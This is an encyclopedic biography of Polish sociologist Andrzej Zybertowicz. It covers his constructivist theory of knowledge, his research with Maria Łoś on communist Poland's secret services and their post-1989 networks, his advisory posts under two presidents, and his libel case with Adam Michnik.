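# Andrzej Zybertowicz: Toruń sociologist and adviser to Polish presidents

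## Education, Toruń career and the sociology of knowledge

Andrzej Zybertowicz (born 1954) is a Polish sociologist who made his academic career at Nicolaus Copernicus University in Toruń, in northern Poland, and advised two Polish presidents, Lech Kaczyński and Andrzej Duda. Readers who follow AI policy will most likely encounter him as a critic of digital technology. In *Wojna, której nie widać?* ("A war no one sees?"), Rosińska (2023) reviewed a book-length interview in which he takes the role of techno-sceptic opposite a moderate enthusiast, though she thought his scepticism more apparent than real. He had earlier studied the secret services of communist Poland and the sociology of knowledge, which examines how social conditions shape what people and institutions accept as knowledge.

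A communist party ruled Poland from the late 1940s until 1989 and relied on a secret police force, known in its last decades as the SB (Służba Bezpieczeństwa). In 1980 a wave of strikes produced Solidarity, a trade union that grew within months into a mass opposition movement. The government imposed martial law in December 1981, suspended the union and interned thousands of people without trial. Party rule ended after party leaders and part of the opposition negotiated partly free elections in early 1989, and Solidarity won them that June.

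The settlement left most people of the old system at liberty and many of them in their jobs, and Poles have argued ever since about how much of that system survived with them. Two proposals kept the dispute going: lustration, which meant vetting public figures for past collaboration with the secret police, and decommunisation, the removal of the old elite from public office. In *Paradoksy niewiedzy i ukryci aktorzy* ("Paradoxes of ignorance and hidden actors"), Zybertowicz (2003) sided with those who thought much of the system had survived. He argued that informal networks of interest had turned the region's new democracies partly into façades, and he pointed to unregulated lobbying, corruption and large frauds whose main culprits usually went unpunished. Most researchers treated these as temporary and marginal pathologies, but he considered them central to the change. He granted that some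 of the accusations in the press might be exaggerated or poorly supported, but based his case on the failure of the courts, parliament and the media to clear most of them up. That failure is a reason for suspicion, but it is not proof.

### Degrees and posts

The fullest dated account of his career is a 2017 speaker biography from Cybersecforum, a cybersecurity conference. From 1973 to 1977 he studied history, specializing in archival science, in Toruń and at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań. He began working in a philosophy department at the Toruń university in 1977. In 1985 he earned a doctorate in historical methodology at Poznań, and in 1989 he moved to the Department of Sociology in Toruń. In 1997, in his early forties, he received his habilitation in sociology from the University of Warsaw. The habilitation is a Polish post-doctoral degree that qualifies a scholar for senior academic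 posts.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s he held visiting scholarships at universities in Oxford, Cambridge, Sydney and Ann Arbor. He was a visiting fellow at Clare Hall, Cambridge, and a visiting research scholar in law at Macquarie University in Sydney, according to the publisher's author note to Łoś and Zybertowicz's *Privatizing the Police-State* (2000), a book on the secret services.

Zybertowicz directed the Institute of Sociology in Toruń from 1998 to 2006. In the last years of that term, according to Cybersecforum, he also sat on the Science Studies Committee of the Polish Academy of Sciences, headed a new department for the study of interest groups, and chaired the local committee for the European Sociological Association's 2005 congress. In 2006 he set up a postgraduate programme in the sociology of internal security. He began working for the state around the time his directorship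 ended.

English biographies call him "Professor" without specifying whether they mean a university post or the state title. In Poland, a scholar with a habilitation can hold the post of university professor, while the head of state confers the title of professor. The publisher's note of 2000 and the German criminology catalogue KrimDok, in *Zybertowicz, Andrzej 1954-*, give his rank as Associate Professor, which fits the university post but isn't evidence that he holds the state title. Cybersecforum introduced him in 2017 as a "Research Fellow" and then as "Professor" a few lines later. It also described him as a presidential adviser on state security since January 2008, but he held that post under Lech Kaczyński, who died in 2010. Its "since" dates therefore don't reliably show what he was doing in 2017 or what he does now.

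His present status at the university is unclear. The Institute of Sociology's page *Department of Sociology of Social Change*, which covers the successor to the department he headed, names five researchers but not him. The page describes research topics rather than listing staff, so the omission suggests that he has left the department but does not show whether he has retired.

### Under communism

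Gary T. Marx, an American sociologist of policing, wrote the foreword to the 2000 book. In a revised version, *The Police as Social Change Agents?*, he wrote that both authors had first-hand experience of the Polish secret police. He listed blacklisting, expulsion, internment and involvement in Solidarity, but did not say which applied to which author.

Some of these details can be matched to one co-author by inference. Maria Łoś taught at the University of Warsaw until 1977, then emigrated and made her career in Canada. Solidarity dates from 1980 and the mass internments from the end of 1981, so those two details fit Zybertowicz, who was working in Toruń, much better than Łoś. It is harder to tell who was expelled, because Marx did not say from what. Cybersecforum shows no break in Zybertowicz's employment after 1977, which is evidence against a long dismissal from the university. Blacklisting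 could apply to either of them or to both.

Marx wrote the foreword to commend the book. He thought the authors' experience had sharpened their interest without harming their objectivity, and that they may have taken extra care so that their history as victims would not cast doubt on their findings. He was careless about at least one detail of the Polish setting, calling the Toruń university one of Europe's oldest, whereas Wincławski (1990) dates its foundation to 1945. The foreword is fair evidence that the secret police troubled both authors, but weak evidence for anything more specific about Zybertowicz.

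### *Violence and Cognition*

KrimDok dates Zybertowicz's book *Między dogmatem a programem badawczym* ("Between Dogma and a Research Program") to 1990. He became known among Polish theorists for *Przemoc i poznanie* ("Violence and Cognition"), which the university's press published in 1995 with the subtitle "a study in the non-classical sociology of knowledge". In *Na obrzeżach konstruktywizmu* ("On the edges of constructivism"), Bińczyk (2001) lists eleven reviews of it from 1996 to 1999.

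Zybertowicz (1995) sets out the argument most clearly in *Przyrodoznawstwo a humanistyka w ujęciu teorii kultury* ("Natural science and the humanities in a theory of culture"), an article that reworks parts of the book. It contrasts two models of cognition. On the objectivist model, the world exists independently of anyone's knowledge of it and determines whether a belief is true or false. On the constructivist model, which he defended, people build what they take for reality through a socially conditioned process, and the truth of a belief depends on its social setting. A "fact" is then a conception that people no longer recognise as provisional and conventional, while an "interpretation" is one they still recognise as such.

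Zybertowicz used the model to explain why the natural sciences command much wider agreement than the social sciences. He considered it hackneyed to attribute the difference to the youth of the social sciences, their limited freedom to experiment, or human free will. He also rejected the explanation that natural science is simply truer, arguing that nobody can step outside all human culture to compare a theory with the world as it is in itself.

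His own answer is based on control. People accept a theory when it lets them predict and manipulate something that matters to them. He reasoned that one person's success in controlling some part of experience does not by itself convince others that the theory behind it is true. They have to reckon with it only when it threatens their interests and they cannot fend it off. Here he printed the verb *przemóc* (to overpower) in capitals. It differs by one accent from *przemoc* (violence), the first word of his book's title. On this account, natural science enjoys its standing because it makes possible practices that the surrounding culture cannot resist.

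To explain why a culture can resist sociology but not chemistry, Zybertowicz borrowed a distinction from Jerzy Kmita, a philosopher of the Poznań school. Rules of technical culture work whatever other people think, while rules of symbolic culture work only if enough people respect them. A person who invents a bow can kill with it even if nobody else has ever seen one, but it frightens only a victim who knows what it does. Technical inventions can therefore spread one user at a time, and the people whose authority they undermine often notice too late. A new social theory challenges somebody's authority as soon as anyone voices it, and meets resistance at once.

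Zybertowicz argued that a theory must meet two conditions before a society will recognise it as empirical knowledge. It must be at least minimally sensitive to experience, and it must satisfy what he called the Condition of Incarnation, which requires the culture to take some part of the theory into its practice and change in doing so. He argued that the market was the main driver of incarnation because it freed goods, labour and knowledge from older taboos and let people rearrange them almost as scientists rearrange things in a laboratory. He even said that the theories of natural science owe their validity across cultures to the levelling effect of the world market.

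His example was Louis Pasteur. The French sociologist Bruno Latour had described how Pasteur's methods spread by making French farms more like laboratories. Zybertowicz thought French farmers in the later nineteenth century would probably not have adopted Pasteur's remedies on any scale if they had not been producing for a market, since people had earlier met animal epidemics with resignation. This is plausible for France, but he offered no comparison with farmers elsewhere. Communist governments in his own region suppressed markets for decades yet went on vaccinating cattle and teaching physics, which is hard to reconcile with his general thesis. He mentioned communism only to remark that its destruction of the market was at most a first rehearsal for the upheaval that dismantling scientific "truths" would require.

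A second example came from Ludwik Fleck, the Polish microbiologist and theorist of science. A researcher named Siegel had proposed a different cause for syphilis from the one medicine came to accept. Fleck wrote that if Siegel's finding had caught on, doctors would now classify some cases of syphilis as smallpox or a related disease and others as a constitutional disorder, and the resulting system would have been just as coherent. By Siegel's time, however, the concept of syphilis was too firmly established for that to happen. Zybertowicz concluded that every line of development closes off others. The case shows that the classification might have gone another way, but it doesn't establish whether the rival classification would have led to treatments that worked as well.

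Medicine also interested him because doctors, acting in the name of life and health, may do things to people that moral rules forbid psychologists and sociologists to do. This exception allows technology to reach into family life, sexuality and death. He called in vitro fertilisation and the choice of a child's sex the innocent beginnings of a process that would alter human relations more deeply than the great religious leaders and lawgivers had done. This passage is the part of his 1990s theoretical work closest to his later writing on technology.

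### Objections and standing

The book's boldest claim is that violence is a universal language and gave rise to the first consensus from which people could begin to communicate. Bińczyk, a philosopher at the same university and herself a constructivist, argued that the claim fails by the book's own principles. Violence requires a victim who does not consent and who sees the situation as a threat, and it works because the victim can feel pain. Yet constructivists of Zybertowicz's kind hold that cultures construct both the individual and pain. Violence therefore cannot be the starting point, because a long series of cultural distinctions must come before it. Bińczyk kept a weaker thesis, that once people have made violence into a common language, it can play a constitutive role in how knowledge arises and spreads.

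The objection is strong because Zybertowicz could not easily give the obvious reply, that pain comes before culture. The sociologist Bryan Turner had said much the same, and Zybertowicz had argued that this answer was unsatisfactory because it arbitrarily treated the biologist's account of the body as more basic than all others.

Critics less friendly to constructivism questioned how it accounts for the physical world. In a long review, *Questions toward a Constructivist*, Kałuszyńska (1999) teasingly invited the constructivist to construct or deconstruct the slippers under the bed. Bińczyk (2013), in *(Post)constructivism on Technoscience*, replied that the challenge is misdirected, since nobody constructs anything single-handed. This answers the challenge, but Kałuszyńska also made a harder complaint, that talk of an unknown reality that nonetheless "resists" brings back the division between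 world and knowledge that constructivists had promised to abolish. Zybertowicz's own wording partly supports her, since he granted that something exists outside culture and insisted only that culture determines how it appears to us. Bińczyk instead attributed the resistance to settled metaphors and other people, which is a more radical position than the one Zybertowicz stated.

The dispute was still going when Trela (2001) replied to Zybertowicz in *Świecić światłem odbitym* ("Shining with reflected light"). In 2013 Bińczyk ranked Zybertowicz's position among the best known and most developed versions of constructivism in Poland. By then an informal group at the university had taken the name of the Toruń constructivist school, and its members reprinted one of his texts in a collective volume in 2015. Tarkowski (2016) reviewed the volume in *Przeciw nieporozumieniom konstruktywizm i jego wcielenia*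 ("Against misunderstandings: constructivism and its incarnations") and reported that Zybertowicz answers five main objections there, attributing several to misunderstanding. Researchers had been moving away from social constructivism towards approaches that give more weight to laboratory practice and material things, which Tarkowski took as a sign that some of the criticism had been justified.

Zybertowicz meanwhile had applied this kind of analysis to his own profession. His 2003 article sets out nine paradoxes to explain why scholars of the post-communist transformation neglected the secret services, and he described the resulting ignorance as having institutional roots. As in 1995, he argued that inherited habits of thought determine what researchers can notice. But as a constructivist in 1995, he would not say that one theory is better than another because it is closer to how things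 are. In 2003 he wrote that the prevailing accounts of the transformation suffered from systematic error, which implies that there is something for them to get wrong. He might have answered that his colleagues' accounts fail the test of minimal sensitivity to experience. The argument would then depend on evidence, which on this subject, as Marx warned, includes destroyed files, unwritten orders and interviewees who may be lying.

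## Research on the secret services and the end of communism

Zybertowicz's first book on the secret services, *W uścisku tajnych służb* (*In the Grip of Secret Services*), came out in 1993. Its subtitle refers to the end of communism and "post-nomenklatura networks". The nomenklatura were the people who held posts controlled by the party, and the networks were the ties among them that outlasted party rule.

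One problem he treated there was how a communist state found out what was going on inside it, though he later said he had approached it more by intuition than by theory. He returned to it in an article, *Niewidoczna władza* ("Invisible power", 1997). The Soviet dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had observed that such states worked hard to stop people saying what they thought, and then spent heavily on finding out what they thought. Leaders could not learn this from censored newspapers, and without real markets planners could not learn from prices or competition which factories worked. Zybertowicz hypothesized that the secret services filled much of the gap, doing some of the work that private property and competition do in a market economy and some of what a free press does in a democracy.

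Zybertowicz found that practically every factory, ministry, bank and university had a minder from the Interior Ministry, who dealt with the management more or less openly and also ran informers whose names the management was not allowed to know. Henryk Dankowski, a former deputy interior minister, recalled that the SB had warned the country's leaders about managers setting up sham companies inside state factories. The reports reached the party's economic secretary, who acknowledged them and did little. Dankowski had an interest in presenting the SB as a watchdog, though the director of the ministry's archive also mentioned a note on such companies from 1987. Dankowski's account supports the claim that the services were well informed, but also suggests they could not make the party act on what they knew.

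By 1989 the SB employed more than 24,000 people, about 8,000 of whom worked with informers. General Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister, had ordered each of these officers to run at least twelve informers, and from these figures Zybertowicz estimated a total of about 100,000. He acknowledged that the order had probably led officers to sign up people who were of little use.

### The party/police-state

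*Privatizing the Police-State* (2000) combines this research with that of Maria Łoś, a criminologist who had studied the illegal economies of communist countries. It covers the years 1980 to 1998. In a 2002 review, Fijalkowski described its sources as official papers, leaked and declassified documents, press reports and interviews with mostly anonymous insiders.

Brzechczyn (2002), in *Ukryty wymiar transformacji komunizmu* ("The hidden dimension of the transformation of communism"), explained that the authors chose existing models based on how well each captured the role of the services, rather than building a new theory. They rejected "revolution" because Polish politicians had moved cautiously and kept the old legal system and much of the bureaucracy. They preferred "negotiated revolution" and path dependence, the idea that habits and alliances formed under one system shape the next.

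For the 1980s, Łoś and Zybertowicz relied on Brian Chapman, who had published *Police State* in 1970. Chapman distinguished two phases of the totalitarian state. In the first, the party controls the economy, the media and the political police, which are its main instrument. In the second, the party weakens and the police agencies become the dominant apparatus. Łoś and Zybertowicz argued that Poland and the Soviet Union had moved a long way towards the second phase by the 1980s, and they called the result a post-totalitarian party/police-state.

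Their evidence came largely from the period around martial law. In 1980 provincial police commands received orders to send their information straight to Warsaw, bypassing the provincial party committees. Under martial law more than 8,000 military commissars went into state institutions, and generals took over ministries and seats in the party leadership. In his 1997 article Zybertowicz added testimony from Marek Ochocki, a provincial police commander, who recalled Kiszczak telling commanders in 1981 that they answered only to the ministry. He also printed contrary testimony from Władysław Pożoga, another general from the services, who could not remember a police chief winning a dispute with a provincial party secretary.

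Brzechczyn, a philosopher and historian from Poznań, thought the authors had not shown that Poland was a police state. They first applied the term to the whole of the Interior and Defence ministries, but elsewhere only to the Interior Ministry and the military's intelligence and counterintelligence branches. When presenting their evidence, they returned to the wider meaning without saying so. Under the narrower meaning, the presence of commissars and generals in government points to a military dictatorship instead, and even the new police generals were mostly officers transferred from the army. Provincial police chiefs sat on party executives, but chiefs had to be party members, so this may equally show the party's control of the police. The remaining evidence was the 1980 change in reporting, which he considered far too little because the ministry in Warsaw still answered to the party.

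Brzechczyn also offered counter-evidence. SB officers generally needed the party's permission to recruit informers among its members. The state also declared amnesties for political prisoners in 1983, 1984 and 1986, although the secret police had spent years tracking these people and had good reason to want them kept in prison. He concluded that the party leadership had decided on the amnesties for wider political reasons, and that the secret police had grown monstrously large and privileged but remained the party's tool.

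The argument from the amnesties is weaker than it looks. According to Zybertowicz, officers used the amnesty of July 1986 to hold more than 5,000 "explanatory and warning" talks, and Pożoga said that one purpose was to pick out candidates for recruitment. A police force that relies on informers can gain from releasing prisoners, but that does not show that the police made the decision, and Brzechczyn's point about the army stands. General Wojciech Jaruzelski headed both the government and the party from October 1981, and he had put Kiszczak, a friend and former chief of military intelligence, in charge of the Interior Ministry. Because a few soldiers held so many offices, it is hard to say which institution ruled the others. Zybertowicz partly conceded this in a 1997 footnote, writing that some ambiguity about whether the police dominated the rulers or were used by them was probably unavoidable.

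### Regulation by infiltration

Łoś and Zybertowicz's account of how the police controlled people depends much less on who gave the police their orders. It starts from the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison in which a guard in a central tower could look into any cell without the prisoners seeing him. The French philosopher Michel Foucault treated it as a model of modern power, in which people police themselves because they know somebody may be watching but cannot check. Łoś and Zybertowicz argued that communist Poland had a stronger version, because the watcher might be a colleague or a friend. They called this "regulation by infiltration", the control of a society through people's knowledge that anyone may be a secret informer. People under such control stop trusting one another and come to believe that any resistance will only give the SB more information.

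Zybertowicz drew partly on his own memory in this research. In the first months of martial law the SB summoned thousands of people for questioning and invited many of them to collaborate, often without trying to follow up. One colleague, asked after an interrogation what the officers had wanted to know, answered, "They know everything!" In the spring of 1982 Zybertowicz and his friends wondered whether the real purpose was to make everyone believe that informers were everywhere. A former SB officer later confirmed their guess to him.

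Zybertowicz also found documentary support in an unpublished history by a former ministry official with access to the archives. Under guidelines of June 1982, officers were to release internees in ways that would compromise them among their own people and arouse suspicion. By the middle of July officers had held 14,500 individual talks with internees, and 950 people had agreed to collaborate. The guidelines support the thesis better than the number of recruits does, because they show that the ministry was trying to create distrust for its own sake.

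Brzechczyn objected that none of this fits an army, whose soldiers wear uniforms, live together in barracks and take open orders from commanders everyone can identify. He added that a secret police cannot gather its agents and seize power as an army can, because its strength lies in agents who are dispersed and do not know one another. The account he was criticizing also shows that infiltration had limited effects, since Solidarity survived several years of state attempts to destroy it.

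### The "constructive" opposition

Łoś and Zybertowicz divided the state's dealings with Solidarity into three periods. In 1980 and 1981 the state tried to steer the union from inside. When that failed, it imposed martial law and tried until 1985 to eliminate the opposition. They believed that after Jaruzelski met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, the party's inner leadership probably concluded that this was impossible and began to shape the opposition instead. It distinguished a "constructive" opposition, which it could deal with, from a "destructive" one. The long-term aim was to draw part of the opposition into a settlement that suited the communist elite. Łoś and Zybertowicz described how the services infiltrated opposition groups, influenced the choice of Solidarity's delegates and worked on public opinion before the Round Table, the talks of early 1989 that led to the partly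 free elections.

The police did have such ambitions. The historian Andrzej Paczkowski, whom Zybertowicz cited, found that in the autumn of 1981 the ministry planned to intern Solidarity's "extremists" and replace them with activists it had chosen, creating a new and obedient union. The plan did not produce a union that could take Solidarity's place. It shows what the ministry was willing to try, but it is little evidence of how far the ministry succeeded eight years later.

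The main question is whether the opposition negotiators of 1989 acted independently. In a later account Brzechczyn described the Polish change of 1988–1991 as a compromise between the party leadership and the Solidarity movement under Lech Wałęsa, which treats the opposition as an independent actor. Historians have also looked for causes well beyond Poland. In a debate published as *The Transformation of the Soviet Bloc* (Brzechczyn, Dudek and colleagues, 2024), Antoni Dudek put economic failure first and added the American arms build-up, Gorbachev's reforms and the revival of nationalism and religion. Brzechczyn stressed relations between the superpowers, the strength of each country's opposition and the way local leaders responded. Neither listed the steering of the opposition by secret services as a cause in his opening statement. Łoś and Zybertowicz could accept all these causes and still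 hold that the services influenced who took part in the negotiations, but that influence would then explain the terms of the settlement better than the collapse itself.

### From political to economic capital

The authors argued that after 1989 members of the old elite exchanged their political capital for economic capital, then used their wealth to regain political power. The secret services were well placed to help. Under communism the state had run foreign trade through about 200 trading companies, and intelligence officers had held undeclared posts in many of them. These officers understood foreign markets and bank transfers when few other Poles did. Zybertowicz later added that Western corporations arriving in the early 1990s were eager to hire former officers as guides to privatisation, and that foreign capital therefore strengthened the old networks.

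The best-known case in this research was FOZZ, a state fund for servicing Poland's foreign debt that became the centre of one of the country's largest financial scandals. By 1997 Zybertowicz could report that the main suspect and several of his associates had been secret collaborators of military intelligence. He put the sums involved at tens and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, and called the role of military intelligence beyond doubt but not fully clear. The ties are suggestive but do not establish that the service directed the fraud, because a collaborator may also steal on his own account. Fijalkowski noted that the affair was still unresolved when she wrote.

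The book had firmer figures on the services themselves. Kiszczak remained interior minister until July 1990, well into the term of the first Solidarity-led government. According to Brzechczyn's account of the book, 14,000 of the 24,000 SB officers applied for vetting and about 10,000 passed. Of the rest, some retired early, and others joined the ordinary police or founded private security firms. Former SB officers made up two-thirds of the new civilian service, the Office for State Protection. The private security industry grew to 7,177 registered companies, according to Fijalkowski, and the book's estimate of its workforce ranged from 47,000 to 250,000. These figures document continuity of personnel but do not show whom the former officers were working for.

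From the second half of 1989 until early 1990, officials destroyed files that might have settled such questions: transcripts of Politburo meetings, personal files of the Interior Ministry and records of military counterintelligence. The counterintelligence records included at least 282 cases against the opposition. Zybertowicz quoted Janusz Okrzesik, who chaired a parliamentary inquiry into the military files and thought that one motive was to hide the fact that military counterintelligence had spied on civilians. This explanation is simpler than the idea that somebody was covering up plans for the future.

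Brzechczyn had no serious objections to the book's empirical side. He wrote that its value was hard to overestimate, however one classified the Polish state of the 1980s. He agreed that the police structures had not disappeared in 1989 and still had a strong, often sinister influence.

### Hidden actors and the charge of conspiracy thinking

Łoś and Zybertowicz expected critics to call this a conspiracy theory. In a passage that Marx quoted in his foreword, they denied describing "a comprehensive conspiratorial mechanism that co-ordinates and permeates all relevant actions". They argued that loosely related groups with some common interests could push events in the same direction without a central plan. Zybertowicz repeated the point in 2003, writing that the services had not invented the transformation and did not rule Poland alone. In his account, hidden actors planned some things, took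 advantage of surprises and made mistakes.

Most of the book keeps to this disclaimer, because its claims about vetting, companies and files are specific enough to check. Zybertowicz kept to it less well when he wrote about the opposition. Jan Widacki, a deputy interior minister after 1989, had dismissed the Bureau of Studies, a unit set up in 1982 to infiltrate the Solidarity underground, arguing that its targets now governed the country. In the 1997 article Zybertowicz replied that the same fact could be read quite differently, and asked whom these people served, given how deeply the police had infiltrated their circles. But if either defeat or victory for the opposition would show the power of the police, the outcome is not evidence either way. He also speculated there, without direct proof, that the services had stepped up repression before the Round Table to raise the stakes, and that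 the unexplained deaths of three priests perhaps belonged in this context.

Fijalkowski called the book groundbreaking and thought the authors were right not to reject conspiracy theory outright. She considered it a weakness that their conclusions could not be corroborated, but suggested comparing Poland with Russia, where former KGB officers held many key positions. The comparison helps less than she supposed, because what former officers achieved in Russia is a poor guide to what they achieved in Poland. In the 2024 debate, Dudek treated Russia and most other post-Soviet states as following a separate, eastern path that had not led to liberal democracy.

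Few of Zybertowicz's colleagues studied the secret services, and in 1997 he wondered whether this neglect was itself a legacy of communism. He pointed out that a recent Polish dictionary of political science had no entries for police, coercion or violence. In *Sztuka zapominania* ("The art of forgetting", 1998) he described how mass infiltration, once real but largely hidden, had become unreal but partly exposed. He told the story first from an objectivist view of knowledge and then from a postmodern one, an approach that at least acknowledged the tension between his constructivism and his factual claims.

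Zybertowicz developed the idea in nine paradoxes in 2003. He observed in the "paradox of the vanishing actor" that classic models of communism treat the secret police as a pillar of the system, while models of its end hardly mention them, as though such a large apparatus had left behind no people, money or information worth taking over. In another paradox, he argued that the braver and better organised a dissident group was, the more informers the police placed in it. Former dissidents therefore had painful reasons not to look closely. He thought this partly explained why decommunisation failed, because infiltration had made it hard to distinguish the people who should carry it out from those they should remove. He added that the phrase "conspiracy theory" had become a tool for controlling thought.

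Marx suggested plainer reasons, that a new democracy may need a heroic story of its origins and that social scientists prefer topics that suit their methods. Both men explained why scholars might neglect a true thesis, but scholars also neglect theses with little evidence, and much of the evidence on this subject was anonymous or had been destroyed. The profession did not exclude Zybertowicz. He presented a later version of the argument, *AntyRozwojowe Grupy Interesów* ("Anti-development interest groups", 2005), at the 2004 congress of Polish sociologists, and the *Polish Sociological Review* printed it in English.

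His strongest argument for the hidden actors was that several large frauds took place in firms and institutions officially protected by counterintelligence, among them an aircraft factory in Mielec and the Military University of Technology. The officers' job there was to run informers, and Zybertowicz considered it highly improbable that they had noticed nothing. That is reasonable, but they could have known about the frauds without organising them. Dankowski's story of the reports that the party's economic secretary left unanswered shows that officers could know a good deal without being able to change anything.

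### *III RP. Kulisy systemu*

Zybertowicz presented the thesis to a general audience in *III RP. Kulisy systemu* ("The Third Republic: Behind the Scenes of the System"), a book of conversations with the journalist Joanna Lichocka. The Third Republic is the Polish state since 1989. The publisher advertised the book by asking whether the services' role was overrated or whether they were powerful enough to steer the whole arrangement. The disclaimer of 2000 had ruled out the second possibility.

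The first chapter deals more with voters than with agents. Zybertowicz maintained that Poles were split, beneath the party divisions, into supporters and opponents of the order that came out of the Round Table. His "electorate of the Third Republic" included voters for several parties, from the post-communist left to the liberal centre, and also some non-voters, since their passivity allowed the system to continue. Counting indifference and discouragement as consent makes the system's support look very large.

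He also returned to the "refusal of knowledge", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski. His example was a television discussion of an official report on the air force regiment that flew Poland's leaders. The guests were appalled that no government had managed to reform the regiment, but they went no further. If they had, he thought, they would have had to ask what deeper interests protected such failures and how their own station helped keep those interests in place. He complained that analysts of Polish society almost never examined their own part in what they diagnosed. The same criticism could be applied to his own position, since by then he had advised a president from one side of the division he was describing.

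## State posts and advice to two presidents, from 2006

Law and Justice, the party of the twin brothers Lech and Jarosław Kaczyński, came to power in 2005 promising to break up networks that it believed had survived communism. Lech became president that December, and Jarosław became prime minister in July 2006. Zybertowicz had argued for more than a decade that secret-service officers held such networks together. From 2006 he took several posts that brought him close to the services.

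### Posts and dates

In his first post, in 2006 and 2007, Zybertowicz advised the commission that vetted officers of the WSI (Wojskowe Służby Informacyjne), Poland's military intelligence and counterintelligence service, according to his Warsaw Security Forum speaker biography, *Andrzej Zybertowicz*. Parliament dissolved the WSI in 2006, and officers who wanted to join its successors had to submit declarations about their past work, which the commission checked. In the same period he chaired the programme committee of the Central Training Centre at the Internal Security Agency, one of the two civilian services that had replaced the Office for State Protection. The committee's name suggests that he had a say in what the agency taught its officers.

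Zybertowicz became security adviser to Jarosław Kaczyński in July 2007 and held the post until November, when the government left office after losing an early election. In January 2008 he became security adviser to President Lech Kaczyński. That post ended no later than April 2010, when the president died in an air crash near Smolensk, Russia.

From 2009 to 2010 Zybertowicz also headed an energy security team. The team was part of the president's chancellery, the general office of the head of state, according to his Warsaw Security Forum biography. The BBN (Biuro Bezpieczeństwa Narodowego, the National Security Bureau) is a separate body that supports the president on military and strategic matters, according to the public broadcaster Polskie Radio. Neither the Warsaw Security Forum biography nor the one from Cybersecforum mentions a post as adviser to the head of the BBN, so the dates of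 any such role remain uncertain.

The start and end dates of his work for Andrzej Duda, president from August 2015 to August 2025, are also uncertain. Dziennik.pl's collection of news items, *prof. Andrzej Zybertowicz*, calls him Duda's adviser in December 2016 and again in September 2024. He probably held the role for longer, but these are the earliest and latest dates the reports establish. Cybersecforum in 2017 and Dziennik.pl in 2022 give his exact title as social adviser (*doradca społeczny*), an honorary and normally unpaid position.

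| Dates | Post | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–07 | Adviser to the commission vetting the WSI | Warsaw Security Forum |
| 2006–07 | Chair of the programme committee, Central Training Centre of the Internal Security Agency | Warsaw Security Forum |
| July–November 2007 | Security adviser to Prime Minister Jarosław Kaczyński | Warsaw Security Forum, Cybersecforum |
| From January 2008, until April 2010 at the latest | Security adviser to President Lech Kaczyński | Cybersecforum |
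| 2009–10 | Head of the energy security team in the president's chancellery | Warsaw Security Forum |
| By December 2016, until at least September 2024 | Social adviser to President Andrzej Duda | Dziennik.pl, Cybersecforum |

There is no known record of Zybertowicz holding a post under Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki. The medical news site Medexpress named five of Nawrocki's social advisers, and Zybertowicz was not among them, but the list was incomplete.

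### What an adviser decides

The Polish constitution gives advisers no powers. The president can veto bills and ratify treaties and is the supreme commander of the armed forces, while the government runs the ministries and the secret services. An adviser can draft a paper, brief the president or argue for a policy, but cannot sign a bill or give an officer an order, and the president can ignore the advice.

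The title of social adviser is a poor guide to how much a president relies on the person who holds it. Duda gave it to his daughter, Kinga, and told the public that she was not paid for the work, as TVN24 reported in *President Duda's daughter appointed as his social advisor*. Nawrocki told his advisers that each of them was an expert in a different field and could talk to different communities, according to Medexpress.

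Zybertowicz's opportunities to influence policy also depended on who was in government. In 2007 he advised a prime minister who controlled the services directly. From 2008 to 2010 he advised President Lech Kaczyński, whose political opponents ran the government under Donald Tusk, so the government might not have acted even on advice that Kaczyński accepted. Duda's political allies governed for most of his two terms, but Zybertowicz then held only the honorary post.

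The dissolution of the WSI is the policy closest to Zybertowicz's research, but Law and Justice had its own reasons for distrusting the military services. The historian Sławomir Cenckiewicz oversaw the liquidation, according to Polskie Radio. Zybertowicz's advisory post shows that the commission wanted his expertise, but not that his advice changed the law or what happened to any officer.

His work under Duda is more visible in press comments than in policy. When opposition deputies protested in parliament in December 2016, he said that they were looking for a way to get noticed and lived in a closed world of their own. In April 2017, after an American attack in Syria, he told reporters that Duda was in contact with the heads of the secret services and that terrorists might mobilise in response. Earlier that week, he had mistakenly included Finland in a Twitter list of NATO members that had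 reduced their part in Eurocorps, a multinational military headquarters. Finland did not join NATO until 2023. Later in the month he assessed the French presidential candidates and saw both advantages and worries for Poland in Emmanuel Macron's programme. Dziennik.pl reported all of these remarks and identified him as the president's adviser. They show him commenting on policy and, in the Syrian case, passing on information about the president, but not making decisions.

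Zybertowicz also proposed a state system of "narrative security" to protect Poland against hostile information. In a June 2022 interview with the newspaper *Polska Times*, he applied similar reasoning to Poland's political allies in the European Union. He said Poland was spending billions on rockets and tanks and should also spend billions on starting a discussion in the EU about correcting the basic formulas of the democratic order. Dziennik.pl ran the story under a headline about the EU mainstream attacking Poland.

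Neither proposal is known to have a law, budget or office to carry it out. A narrative security system would also need somebody to decide which stories were hostile, and that power would be open to the same complaint he made in 2003 about the label "conspiracy theory".

### The Michnik lawsuits

Zybertowicz's most fully documented dispute began in March 2007, when the government was extending lustration to journalists and some were refusing to take part. In a telephone interview for the daily *Rzeczpospolita*, he objected to personal arguments in this debate. As an example, he said that Adam Michnik, a former dissident and the editor-in-chief of the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza*, had said many times, "I spent so many years in prison, so now I am right". Zybertowicz added that moral integrity in one situation does not guarantee sound judgement in another.

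Michnik's lawyer offered to settle in return for an apology. Zybertowicz refused and published the lawyer's letter in *Rzeczpospolita*, and Michnik sued at the end of April. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Zybertowicz v. Poland* (2017), Zybertowicz told the Warsaw Regional Court that he knew of no speech in which Michnik had used those words. He maintained that he had paraphrased an attitude, and he submitted many statements from 1982 to 2007 in which Michnik had referred to his time in prison.

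The regional court relied on a dictionary's rule that a colon introduces direct quotations. The published text had a colon before Michnik's supposed words, so the judges treated them as a quotation and found it false. They also held that nobody can paraphrase a set of moral views. In December 2007 they ordered Zybertowicz to publish an apology on one of the newspaper's first three pages and pay 10,000 złoty, about 2,380 euros, to charity. He lost on appeal in October 2008 and complied, and the Supreme Court dismissed his last appeal in February 2010.

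In November 2008 Zybertowicz's supporters gave the ombudsman a letter about the case, "Defending freedom of expression", signed by several thousand people. They argued that a commentator has the right to express this kind of opinion about other people in a debate. Five days later a group of intellectuals replied with a letter called "Against lies". They wrote that no law protects spreading untrue information, and that freedom of expression ends where it harms another person's dignity and good name.

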